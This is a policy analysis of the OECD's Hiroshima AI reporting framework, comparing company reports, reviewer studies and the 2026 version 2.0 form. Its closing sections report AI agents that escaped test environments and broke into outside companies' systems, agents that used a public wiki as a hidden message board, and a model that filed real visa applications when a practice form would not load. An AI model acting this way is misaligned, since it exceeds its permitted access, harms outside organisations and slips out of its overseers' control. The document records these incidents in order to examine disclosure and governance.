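SoftBank described one firm rule: if a commercial service fails to meet its quality standards, "we decide not to release them". It did not say what the standards are or whether any service had failed them. Its red-teaming covers harmful answers, bias and privacy. Outsiders contribute mainly through an AI ethics committee, which SoftBank set up in April 2024 and mentions with that date in seven answers. The committee includes external experts, but nothing in the report suggests that they test models.

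NEC uses the phrase "independent external testing" loosely, applying it to penetration tests that an "in-house" team or specialists from another NEC group company may carry out, as long as they do not belong to the project they are testing. Such a team may well be competent, and it is more independent than the developers, but few readers would call it external. For generative AI, NEC reported that outside parties do assess security. Its most exact figure is that it scans internet-facing servers four times a year, which is ordinary IT security and would apply to a company with no AI.

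Preferred Networks wrote in one answer that "we are considering implementing red team testing" for its language models, and that an external organisation would carry it out. In two later answers it wrote that red-teaming tests "are conducted as necessary". These statements could both be true if the later answers are about other products, but the company did not explain. The OECD publishes answers without editing them, and NTT's answer on security still begins with 追記, a Japanese drafting note meaning "addendum".

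One reasonable defence of the Japanese companies is that expensive tests for weapons risks might have been a poor use of money, because someone planning an attack would get less help from a small model than from the most capable ones. NTT wrote that it was researching "extremely lightweight models" compared with GPT-4, and that the systems it described under security use existing foundation models without further training. NEC also offers lightweight models. In action 1, the G7 asked developers to consider the severe risks only "as appropriate", which leaves room for that judgement.

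But none of the four made this argument. A company could have done so in one sentence, for example by saying that it had considered weapons and cyber risks and judged its models too weak to add to them. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a company considered these risks at all.

Japan's nine reports show that large Japanese companies were willing to take part in a process their government had started. Some had closer contact with it. Preferred Networks, for example, listed a group on the G7 reporting framework among its government work. The group was at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which leads Japan's work on the HAIP. But the four reports compared here contain almost nothing on frontier risk, so the number of Japanese participants is weak evidence that Japanese companies were worried about it.

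### What the frontier developers added to their published documents

Anthropic's report added almost nothing new. In 36 of its 39 answers, Anthropic referred the reader to the Transparency Hub on its website. The three exceptions were a "yes" on incident reports, an answer on staff training and one on telling users that they are dealing with an AI. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds and is included in METR's survey. Anthropic named the policy several times in the report but did not explain what is in it. Perhaps the most informative detail is that all new staff learn about the policy when they join and hear updates at company-wide meetings.

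Anthropic's report links to a hub on its website that the company says it updates with each new model, so someone who follows the links a year later might find different text. The OECD's archive then records that Anthropic reported in April 2025, but very little of what the company was doing at the time. Anthropic could fairly reply that copying its website into a form would help nobody, and that a reader who follows the links will learn more about severe risks than from most of the longer reports.

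OpenAI put much more into its report, though most of the substance on frontier risk came from documents it had already published. It cited its Preparedness Framework for the thresholds, the GPT-4o system card for the red-teaming figures and the o1 system card for the examples of outside tests. The new information was mostly about OpenAI's organisation, with little about how dangerous its models were. For instance, the company classes risks as acceptable, needing mitigation or unacceptable, and a safety board shared with Microsoft reviews launches in some circumstances.

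The report was also less complete than the Preparedness Framework behind it, which OpenAI revised in April 2025, the same month it reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes five tests that OpenAI now applied before treating a capability as a serious risk: the harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. OpenAI did not explain these tests to the OECD. It also did not explain that it had separated well-understood dangers, for which it had safeguards, from those it was still researching, or that it had promised to publish reports on its safeguards alongside those on capabilities.

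Google reported on 18 April, then published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September. The framework identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards, and describes how Google will detect when a model reaches them and what it will do then. The OECD encouraged organisations to update their reports once a year, so anyone relying on the April report that autumn was reading an account that predated Google's current policy.

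The Japanese companies had published less beforehand, so their reports repeated less. NEC keeps its detailed rules on AI governance confidential, and Preferred Networks normally shares test results only with customers whose contracts require it. Without the reports, an outsider would probably have struggled to learn that NEC counts colleagues from the same group as external testers, or that Preferred Networks had not yet decided to red-team its language models. The OECD's form therefore seems to have produced more new information in its first year about companies some way behind the frontier than about Anthropic or OpenAI.

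## 2025 to January 2026: why companies reported and how reviewers judged the reports

No company had to report to the OECD, so those that did must have expected some benefit. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) asked people at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations what that benefit was. Bogen and colleagues' review of 24 reports, published in January 2026, focused more on what readers could learn from them. Brookings produced the review with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit organisation.

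### The Tokyo interviews

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, who work at three Japanese universities, interviewed staff from all seven Japanese companies in the first batch and from four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). They held the interviews online in April and May 2025, taking 30 to 45 minutes per company. They usually spoke to the people who had drafted their company's report. They promised interviewees anonymity and asked for their own views rather than their employers'. Most of the interviewees attended a meeting at the University of Tokyo on 3 June, along with officials from MIC and the Cabinet Office and members of Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), the government body for AI evaluation and safety guidance.

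The interviews covered only organisations that had chosen to report, so they cannot show why others did not. The researchers also failed to reach eight of the 19 in time, including Anthropic and every organisation based outside Japan and the United States. In "a few cases" they spoke only to someone at a company's Japanese branch, who may not have known why head office decided to report. This probably affects much of the American evidence, since only four of the companies interviewed were foreign.

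The researchers were also close to the process they were studying. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, a set of slides from July 2025 by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, lists Ema's affiliations as the University of Tokyo and Japan AISI. Iida, who had chaired the HAIP negotiations, opened the June meeting. These connections must have helped the researchers get access. But an employee whose company had reported mainly to please the government would be unlikely to say so in front of the officials concerned, and might not have told the researchers either.

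### Whom the companies were writing for

Ema and colleagues found that companies had five audiences in mind. They did not count how many companies were writing for each.

| Audience | Examples | What companies hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | The G7 and the OECD | Visibility, and credit for following international norms |
| Policymakers | Ministries and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
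| Business partners | Corporate customers and outside developers | Clear contracts and responsibilities |
| The public | Consumers, shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
| Their own staff | Employees in different departments | A shared understanding of AI governance |

At a public event in Tokyo in November 2025, eight companies explained why they had reported (Tokyo College, *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, 2025). Miho Naganuma of NEC said that the company thought the HAIP very likely to match Japan's future policies, because Japanese officials were so involved in it, and wanted industry's views included early. Muneki Nemoto of NTT said that the company had received more inquiries from institutional investors since speaking publicly about its work. ABEJA's Naohiro Furukawa said that an invitation from Ema had been a key reason for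 taking part.

The American companies talked more about conflicting laws. At the launch of the Brookings study, recorded in Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Google's David Weller said governments were pursuing similar aims through very different rules, which made it harder to deploy AI. Amanda Craig of Microsoft hoped the reports would help companies agree on good practice. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Salesforce's Goldman also complained that rules differ between countries. The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), from the industry group Business at OECD, called the framework "a promising potential tool" for coherent global governance of AI and backed efforts to make countries' rules more compatible.

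A company could have any of these motives without worrying about frontier risk. NEC's reasoning would apply to almost any form that the Japanese government promoted, whatever its subject. That reasoning also helps explain why Japan produced more reports than any other country, since Japanese companies had more reason than French or British ones to expect their own government to build on the framework.

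### What companies said they gained

Many interviewees valued preparing the report as much as the result, because it made departments talk to each other. At the November event, Fujitsu's Momoko Hosono described bringing together the company's research, ethics, quality and security teams and its overseas offices, which had different priorities. Rakuten found it could extend many of its existing IT controls to AI. Furukawa, who had been solely responsible for AI governance at ABEJA since 2020, noticed things that had previously been overlooked. Participants gave the OECD similar accounts, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications uses to promote the scheme in *Reporting Framework*.

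These benefits are plausible. A company that has never decided who handles AI incidents will probably respond badly to one, and having to state who is responsible may expose the gap. But the evidence comes mostly from the people who did the reporting, and none of the eight speakers in Tokyo named a safeguard their company had added or a release it had changed as a result. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations in their survey whether completing the form had encouraged changes to internal policy, but do not report how many said yes.

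KDDI found a quicker way to write its report. Koichi Takagi explained that the company replaced "your organization" in each question with its own name and used AI tools such as ChatGPT to write first drafts, which staff then checked and adjusted with other departments. This was sensible because most of the task was rearranging information KDDI had already published. But the more of a report a company can produce this way, the less readers can learn from it about how hard anyone thought about the risks.

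### Trouble with the questions

Interviewees were often unsure whether the OECD wanted them to describe particular models or company-wide policies, and how much detail to give. Companies that both build and use AI did not know which role to write about. Companies that sell to other businesses had documents ready for their customers but were less used to explaining themselves to the public. Furukawa struggled with the term "unreasonable risk", which the OECD had not defined.

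Japanese companies had extra difficulties. Staff had to convince colleagues that the exercise mattered, and Ema and colleagues noted in slides for an OECD workshop that the deadline clashed with the end of Japan's financial year in March. Iida acknowledged that writing in English was a considerable burden. Ema's laboratory responded with a Japanese-language handbook and a worksheet of template answers based on earlier reports. These should help more companies take part, but may also make their answers more alike.

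Some interviewees saw an advantage in the OECD's broad, vague definition of "advanced AI systems" because it let companies write about small language models or AI agents without waiting for a new form. Several also complained that reports differed too much in length and suggested a word or page limit.

### What the Brookings reviewers found

Bogen and colleagues read all the reports published by late November 2025, then ran a survey that drew 110 responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They wanted to hear from organisations that had not reported and from people who barely knew the scheme, two groups the Tokyo study had missed. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. Co-author Valerie Wirtschafter said at the launch that "nothing in here is representative". About half of the respondents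 knew of the framework, though not in detail. Awareness among companies generally is probably lower, since people who answer a survey on AI governance are likely to follow the subject.

The reports differed as much in what they covered as in their length.

| Choice | Reports, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | |
| Practices across the company | 13 |
| A mix of company policies and particular models | 10 |
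| Mainly particular models | 1 |
| **Point of view** | |
| Mainly a developer's | 8 |
| Mainly a deployer's | 6 |
| Mixed or other | 10 |

A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore find that one describes how it tests a model and the other describes its ethics committee. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third referred readers back to their own earlier answers.

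The developers of the large models on which others build have the staff to answer in detail, but Bogen and colleagues concluded that they may disclose less in the form itself because they face the most public scrutiny. Some referred readers to their own published system cards and safety frameworks, and were vague about how they apply them. Linking to its own documents lets a company choose what to emphasise and change the linked page later. Smaller organisations, which had fewer documents to link to, tended to answer directly.

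Anthropic's report shows that the pattern is real, but the explanation for it is less certain. A company may simply not want to maintain the same information in two places, and the reviewers accept that a well-kept public page can inform people well. Only a few frontier developers had reported, and Microsoft, which is also under heavy scrutiny, wrote the longest report.

Telecoms and IT services companies described their ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews thoroughly, but treated AI much like any other business risk and engaged little with the risks of frontier models. The reviewers do not name these companies, but six of the nine Japanese reporters are mainly telecoms or IT companies (NTT, KDDI, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi), so the criticism applies to most of the Japanese reports. It fits the reports by NTT, NEC and SoftBank, which named none of the severe risks in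 the Code of Conduct.

Answers from all types of company were hard to check. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave an error rate or a test score. They also failed to separate measures already in place from planned ones. This is especially serious for frontier risk, because a planned test of whether a model can help with biological weapons offers no protection if that model is already on sale.

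The lists of names suggest that only seven of the 17 organisations on the OECD's task force had reported, or eight if Google's report also counts for Google DeepMind. Three of the rest are research, testing or non-profit bodies that may have had little to describe, but that does not explain why Meta and Mistral AI, which develop AI models, had not reported. The reviewers took the low number as a sign that the incentives to report were too weak.

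They too had ties to the companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which says that donations did not influence the findings. One author had moved to Amazon Web Services before publication, another is a former US ambassador to the OECD, and Microsoft's Craig gave feedback on the study. The study's sharp criticism of large developers suggests that it was not lenient towards the donors. But it does not name the developers it criticizes, although it names TELUS Digital and the tiny consultancy Data Privacy and AI as examples of reporters with little to say on some questions. Like Ema and colleagues, they did not check inside any company whether its answers were true.

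### Flexibility, ranking and verification

The OECD wanted the framework to attract many organisations and to let readers compare them. Its open-ended questions and lack of a ranking help attract organisations. A school and a frontier developer can both complete the form, and a company can mark a question as "not applicable" or describe something it has not finished. This flexibility also makes the reports harder to compare, and readers can mistake a planned safeguard for one already in use.

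At the June meeting, Ema and colleagues presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking to test how far companies would accept comparison. Some participants objected strongly. They worked for companies that a ranking could embarrass, but they also had good arguments. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a low score can stop reporting. Business models also differ, so a company that gives its test results to customers under contract might look secretive beside one that publishes them, even if it tests just as carefully.

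Ema and colleagues also cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people are judged by it. For instance, if reviewers scored companies on the number of red-teaming exercises, a company could raise its score by running many easy ones. The researchers concluded that readers should treat a report as a contribution to public knowledge and give companies credit for submitting one.

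Credit for taking part does little to reward a company for being careful, however. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that a company with better safeguards than its rivals gains little reputation if readers cannot see the difference. They also suspected that some companies might resist comparison precisely because it would expose gaps. They recommended a mix of structured and open questions, with more figures and examples of good answers. Among the details they wanted were:

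- whether a company's safeguards address frontier risks as well as everyday harms
- whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams
- who makes the decision when a risk is high
- which measures are in place and which are only planned

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that companies that choose what to report may avoid some of the hardest subjects. It examines public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Weapons and cyberattacks, which are also severe risks, were among the five that companies acknowledged most. The paper calls for companies to report on a standard set of risks and to say which measures address each one.

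They compare AI reporting with climate reporting, which also began with voluntary disclosures in inconsistent formats. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. This is encouraging, but emissions can be measured in tonnes, and there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. The British cuts also followed a legal requirement, so they are weak evidence of what voluntary reporting can achieve.

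Companies can answer the same precise questions without being ranked. For example, the OECD could ask whether an outside organisation had tested a company's most capable model for dangerous biological knowledge in the past year, and if so, which organisation and when. A company with a small model could answer no and explain why. The two sides disagree about ranking but are closer on this point. Ema and colleagues planned to propose a more structured questionnaire, and participants told the OECD that they would welcome structured answer options.

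They disagree more about verification. Ema and colleagues thought audits might belong in a separate scheme. In their July slides, they left regulators and courts to act against deceptive reports, and journalists, academics and campaigners to spot false claims. That would deal with companies that lie, but not with a company that says it does something "as needed" when it never does it. The threat of legal action could even encourage lawyers to make the answers vaguer, unless the questions also became more precise.

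Bogen and colleagues asked each company to state whether anyone independent had checked parts of its report, who did so, when, and what they found. This more modest request suits a voluntary scheme better than compulsory audits would, because a small company that cannot afford an audit can say that it has not had one, and the OECD does not have to become an inspector. Readers would still need to judge whether the auditor was any good, but they would know whom to contact with questions.

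Security is the best reason for companies to withhold information. Weller argued that companies cannot be fully open about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that experts should compare methods in protected settings such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He also thought people were putting too much pressure on the HAIP to settle best practice on its own. The details of a biological test could help an attacker, but companies could name the tester and give the test date without that risk. Security therefore justifies leaving out much less than many companies did.

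Phil Dawson of Armilla AI, which insures companies against failures of AI systems, said schemes like the HAIP help because somebody inside the company has to collect the information in one place. But he wanted more detail about particular systems, industries and tests. Armilla also asks applicants whether they are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification requires a check by an outside body.

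The reviewers' other recommendations aimed to get more organisations to report and to keep the reports current. They suggested a shorter form for small organisations, opening eligibility to every country that supports the HAIP, and giving organisations that report well an advantage when governments buy AI. They also suggested that companies update their reports after a serious incident or a big jump in a model's abilities, as well as once a year. At the launch, the OECD's Audrey Plonk said 17 more reports were in preparation and that staff were working on a lighter version for deployers and smaller companies.

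## 2026: version 2.0, its reports and a year of AI agent incidents

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers under the French presidency. Organisations from seven countries had tried out a draft. The OECD (2026) said the new version was simpler for smaller firms, let each organisation concentrate on the questions that suited its role, let participants refer to tools in the OECD's catalogue, and covered newer technology such as AI agents. Some of the most useful changes concern frontier risk, although the OECD did not list it among these four improvements.

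### What the OECD changed

The OECD now usually offers a list of practices to tick and then asks for a description or a link, rather than relying on open-ended questions. Question 2 of its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on finding risks before and after release, lists 17 practices, including red-teaming by an organisation's own staff or by independent outsiders, and automatic alerts when a risk passes a threshold. The OECD also asks for a yes or no on whether any government AI safety institute takes part. An institute could contradict a false yes.

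Firm B, the imaginary company that used the words "as needed" to hide its lack of testing, would find that harder to do on this form. It would have to tick the box for outside red-teaming, which would be untrue, or leave it visibly empty. But a tick shows little about how much testing took place. The OECD does not ask for a date, a model or a failure rate beside it, so a company that hired outsiders for two days in 2024 can tick the same box as one whose outside testers spend months on every model.

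Each organisation now states whether it develops models, develops applications, deploys AI or combines these roles. The OECD marks which roles it recommends each question for. For example, it recommends the question on sources of training data for model developers, and the one on securing tests for developers of models or applications. All organisations still fill in the same form, and they may answer questions recommended for other roles if these are relevant to them. The OECD also defined several terms, including red-teaming and AI agents, which it had not done in version 1.

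The most important change for frontier risk is in the first question, which now has a box for organisations that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The OECD gives three examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities". This brings back part of the list of dangers from action 1 of the code, which the OECD had removed after the 2024 pilot.

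In a compulsory follow-up question, the OECD asks how an organisation decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", a word that had puzzled companies in both 2024 and 2025. The OECD now suggests two ways to set a threshold, though it still does not define the word. The threshold can depend on what a model can do, as in the safety commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024, or on how serious, widespread and reversible the harm would be. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe how it makes decisions instead.

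AI agents, absent from version 1, now come up throughout the form. An organisation states whether it builds or deploys them and ticks the controls it applies, such as limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. It can also tick "Not currently implemented", a sensible option because companies admitted to gaps in 2025 when the OECD asked directly. Other boxes cover emergency controls, such as the ability to interrupt an agent or withdraw its authority, and risks from several agents interacting.

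Some of the other additions have little to do with severe risk. Two of them, on testing models in under-represented languages and publishing statistics on how people use AI, come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of pledges linked to India's AI summit. In the copyright question, some boxes resemble a developer's legal defence, such as the one for training that makes "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". A tick there shows that the company considers its training lawful, which almost any company would claim.

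The OECD also still combines subjects that should be separate. A single checkbox on what an organisation publishes about its products covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses "or indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks" (harms that could spread through a whole society). A company that publishes an ordinary user guide can therefore tick the same box as one that publishes its risk thresholds.

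The new mix of structured and open questions follows one of the Brookings recommendations. The OECD did not take up the proposal to ask whether anyone independent had checked a report, at least in the sections on risk, security and governance. Its own limited checks also stayed the same, according to the rules on the trial's site, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD kept its estimate that the form takes three to four hours to fill in. It may have copied this from version 1, since the same page describes only yes-or-no and open-ended questions.

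### Who pledged and who reported

The OECD (2026) said in a press release that the revision would extend the framework "beyond large model developers to the broader ecosystem". A Korean school and several micro-firms had already reported in the first year, so this was a smaller change than it sounds. On 2 October 2026, the OECD published 31 reports that organisations had submitted over the preceding four months. It published four more in November.

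| Country | 2025 | 2 October 2026 | Added in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 4 | 3 | 0 |

One of the six American entries from October has no name in the text of the OECD's list, but it is almost certainly Google's. The only other nameless entry is dated 18 April 2025, the day the OECD published Google's first report. The alphabetical list of pledges also has a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would come.

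France went from no reports to more than any other country, and Japan dropped to second place. The new French participants include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. France hosted the G7 that year and the OECD launched the new form in Paris, so French organisations probably heard much more about it than in 2025. In the first year, Japan's government had similarly promoted the process, which it had started, to Japanese companies. If that explains both results, the number of reports from a country depends more on efforts to recruit participants there than on how much its companies worry about AI.

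The OECD's list of pledges has 56 names, counting Google. By 30 November, 21 of these organisations had a 2026 report listed, and the other 35, including Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, did not. Seven of the Japanese companies that reported in 2025 had pledged to report again, but three of them (SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA) had not yet done so. Ten of the 31 organisations in the October batch, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, had not been on the list of pledges.

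Some of the missing reports may only be late, as Amazon's was in 2025. The deadline has also moved. In July the OECD wanted reports by 1 September for its next analytical review, but in November it gave the cut-off as 15 January 2027.

The yearly renewal has not worked as the OECD's rules describe. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by 30 November, and all nine were past the 12-month limit. The rules allow the OECD to remove them, but their old reports were still on its list. Strict enforcement would have been unfair to companies whose reports fell due in April 2026, a month before the new form came out, but lateness is harder to excuse for those that have had six months to fill it in.

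Making entry easier for small firms did not bring in more of the companies that matter most for frontier risk. Five companies known to have published a frontier safety framework by 2025 reported in each round. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported both times, and the Canadian developer Cohere replaced Amazon in the second round. These companies submitted a fifth of the reports in the first round and about a sixth in the second. Meta, xAI and NVIDIA neither pledged nor reported.

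There is also little sign that the wider reach drove these developers away or made the questions less demanding for them, since the OECD added severe risks to the form at the same time. The drawback is mainly in the summaries, where any percentage for all 31 organisations gives RATP the same weight as OpenAI, though only OpenAI decides whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon. Organisations now state their role on the form, so the OECD could avoid this problem by publishing separate figures for model developers.

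### What the OECD found in the 31 reports

The tick-boxes let the OECD count practices that it had summarised only in general terms in 2025. Its blog post of 23 November, *Inside AI risk management*, presents this as a main benefit of version 2.0, because readers can see both how many organisations report a practice and how each one carries it out. A second OECD post, *Governing agentic AI*, followed on 1 December with figures on AI agents. Both posts give their authors' own views rather than official ones.

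| What organisations reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Building or deploying AI agents | 26 of 31 |
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 of 26 |
| An account of how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's life | 16 of 26 |
| Assessment of the whole system around the model | 8 of 26 |

Some of the 26 organisations have a handful of internal research agents, while others have put agent features into thousands of product releases. The agents' uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

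The last row of the table matters most, because an agent's danger depends heavily on what it can reach. A model that can only write text might give a customer bad advice about a payment, but the same model connected to a company's bank account can send the money. Testing the model alone would miss this difference. The eight organisations in that row also look at an agent's tools, data and memory, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. One of them is a micro-enterprise that checks each AI tool for "which connectors and tools it can reach", so this kind of assessment does not need a large safety team.

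That leaves 18 organisations that use agents without describing such an assessment, and six that reported no specific way of identifying the risks. Some of them may do more than they wrote down, and an organisation with two simple agents may not need to do much. The 20 organisations in the second row may also do less than they reported, since nobody checked. These figures are still more useful than anything in the OECD's summary of the first round. If only eight organisations report a whole-system assessment again next year, readers will know that the practice has not spread.

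Saeri and colleagues welcome version 2.0's structured, role-specific questions and its attention to agents and systemic risks. But they find a basic gap, which is that the OECD does not ask an organisation which AI risks it faces or which safeguard addresses each risk. A company could therefore describe its entire risk management process without naming any specific risk.

The wording of the form supports them. Below the compulsory question on unreasonable risk, the OECD writes that organisations "may" give examples of situations where their systems could pose such a risk. A company could skip the examples, describe its risk committee, tick internal and external red-teaming and list its security controls. Readers would know that it looks for risks, but not whether it had ever considered biological weapons. The questions make it easy for a company to stay vague, though a willing one can still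 be specific. OpenAI named weapons and cyberattacks in 2025 on a form that mentioned neither.

What companies publish elsewhere has the same gap. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the world's 100 largest listed companies reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely connected it to a particular risk. As a precedent for something stricter, they point to ISO 42001, the AI management standard, which requires an organisation to list every control in the standard and justify in writing each inclusion or exclusion. Under a similar rule for risks, a company with a small language model would have to explain why it had left out weapons risks.

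Saeri and colleagues also propose that companies report on different risks according to their size, industry and role. All large companies would cover a short common list, which would probably include AI-enabled cyberattacks. Banks would add fraud, and companies that deploy AI would add the risks of several agents interacting. This would suit a framework that now includes both OpenAI and a freelance marketplace better than asking every company about every risk. Companies might object that naming a risk helps attackers, but Saeri and colleagues answer that a company can acknowledge that a weakness is relevant without describing its defences. American listed companies already do something similar for cybersecurity in general.

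### AI agents in outside systems

While organisations were filling in the new form, several of the developers among them were dealing with agents that had accessed systems they should not have. OpenAI discovered multiple cases in which agents had escaped closed environments and gained unauthorised access to companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal, a cloud provider. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, records these cases. This entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, which relies on news articles and AI-generated summaries, is not connected to the company reports.

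Anthropic disclosed between July and September that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic said the models had been falsely told they were in a simulation, while a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had also confirmed that its Gemini model had entered other companies' systems during tests.

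Other incidents involved no break-in. OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that they wrote roughly 18,000 posts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

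The public learned of these cases in several ways. Independent researchers found the wiki posts, and OpenAI acknowledged them only after a Reuters report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the posts for weeks without disclosing them. Anthropic itself told the US government about the visa applications, then disclosed them publicly in October. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists four groups that brought recent incidents to light: independent researchers, AI developers, companies that the developers' agents had breached, and government evaluators.

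Most of these incidents were already public when the OECD published the companies' reports on 2 October. The Hugging Face breach had been public for two months and the wiki episode for four weeks. The OECD lists Anthropic's report, and one that is almost certainly Google's, under the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's under the third. If those labels reflect when each company filled in the form, Anthropic and Google finished before most of the cases became public, and Anthropic could not have covered the visa applications its model filed in August. OpenAI probably could have described the Hugging Face breach.

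But the OECD did not ask any of them to describe what had gone wrong. Its questions in version 2.0 are about procedures: how an organisation uses incident reports, whether it has a way to receive and share them, who can use it, what type of information it shares and whether it keeps records of its response. A developer whose agents had broken into five outside companies could truthfully give the same answers as one whose agents had never left their test environment. The OECD also does not define "incident" alongside these questions, so a developer could leave out an episode such as the wiki posts because it did not consider them an incident.

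The question on secure testing has the same weakness, although it covers the safeguards that had failed. The OECD lists 15 possible measures there, including isolation from outside networks and a list of the websites or services a system may contact during a test. Anthropic clearly intended isolation, so it might have ticked both in good faith, and readers would have learned nothing about the configuration mistake. Google answered the equivalent question in 2025 with "Testing is performed in appropriately secured environments." That may have been accurate then, but readers could not judge from it how Google checks that an environment is secure, or how quickly it would notice if one was not.

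A developer should first tell the victim and the authorities about a breach, because a yearly report is a slow way to announce one. The reports could still be useful afterwards by setting out in one place what happened at each company, how it found out and what it changed. The OECD could ask for this, because its rules let it request an extra report between the yearly ones. By 30 November none of the three developers had published an update. All four reports the OECD added that month came from other organisations reporting for the first time. The OECD may have asked the developers for information privately, which its rules also allow.

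OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki by saying it had treated the posts as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary security incident. It said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour by AI, and promised its own framework within weeks. Action 4 of the Code of Conduct, which the G7 issued in October 2023, had already asked developers to share information about incidents, and OpenAI had reported in 2025 on how it applied the code. Three years later, OpenAI still saw no clear standard for a case like this, so action 4 had not settled what a developer should disclose, or when.

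### Duties in Europe and the United States

The worst penalty under the reporting framework is removal from a list on the OECD's website. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

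The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, compares the reporting framework with the EU's AI Act. CeSIA found in June 2026 that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters covered by the Act or by its code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign. Of those questions, 58% aligned strongly or partially with the EU requirements. That is a little under half of all the questions in version 2.0. In the other overlapping questions, the OECD and the EU often share only a subject.

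Ségerie and Salter see this as good news for companies, which can reuse evidence they have prepared for the EU. It also limits what a report can add, because a developer that already documents its tests for European regulators has little new to work out for the OECD. The main gain is that the OECD publishes the answers, so customers, researchers and governments outside the EU can read them.

Legal duties are also starting to shape the documents that companies cite for the voluntary code. Anthropic lists the Hiroshima code among the commitments related to a framework it uses to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law. That framework covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document for the practices it considers best, including those that go beyond what the law requires.

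Binding rules did not cover every incident in 2026 either. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. The code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that the wiki posts do not fit neatly into either category. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

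GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, also points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. Reports to California's authorities are not public. A law can therefore give officials information that the public never sees, and the company may still be the only one to investigate what happened. The OECD's framework does better only in that its reports are published, and the OECD would have to ask about actual incidents to make much use of that advantage.

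In the United States, pressure for disclosure came quickly but mostly had no legal force. After the wiki episode, the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved that mandatory rules were needed. Hoefer recounts that when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act fast to remedy any harm. The task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches to the federal government. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

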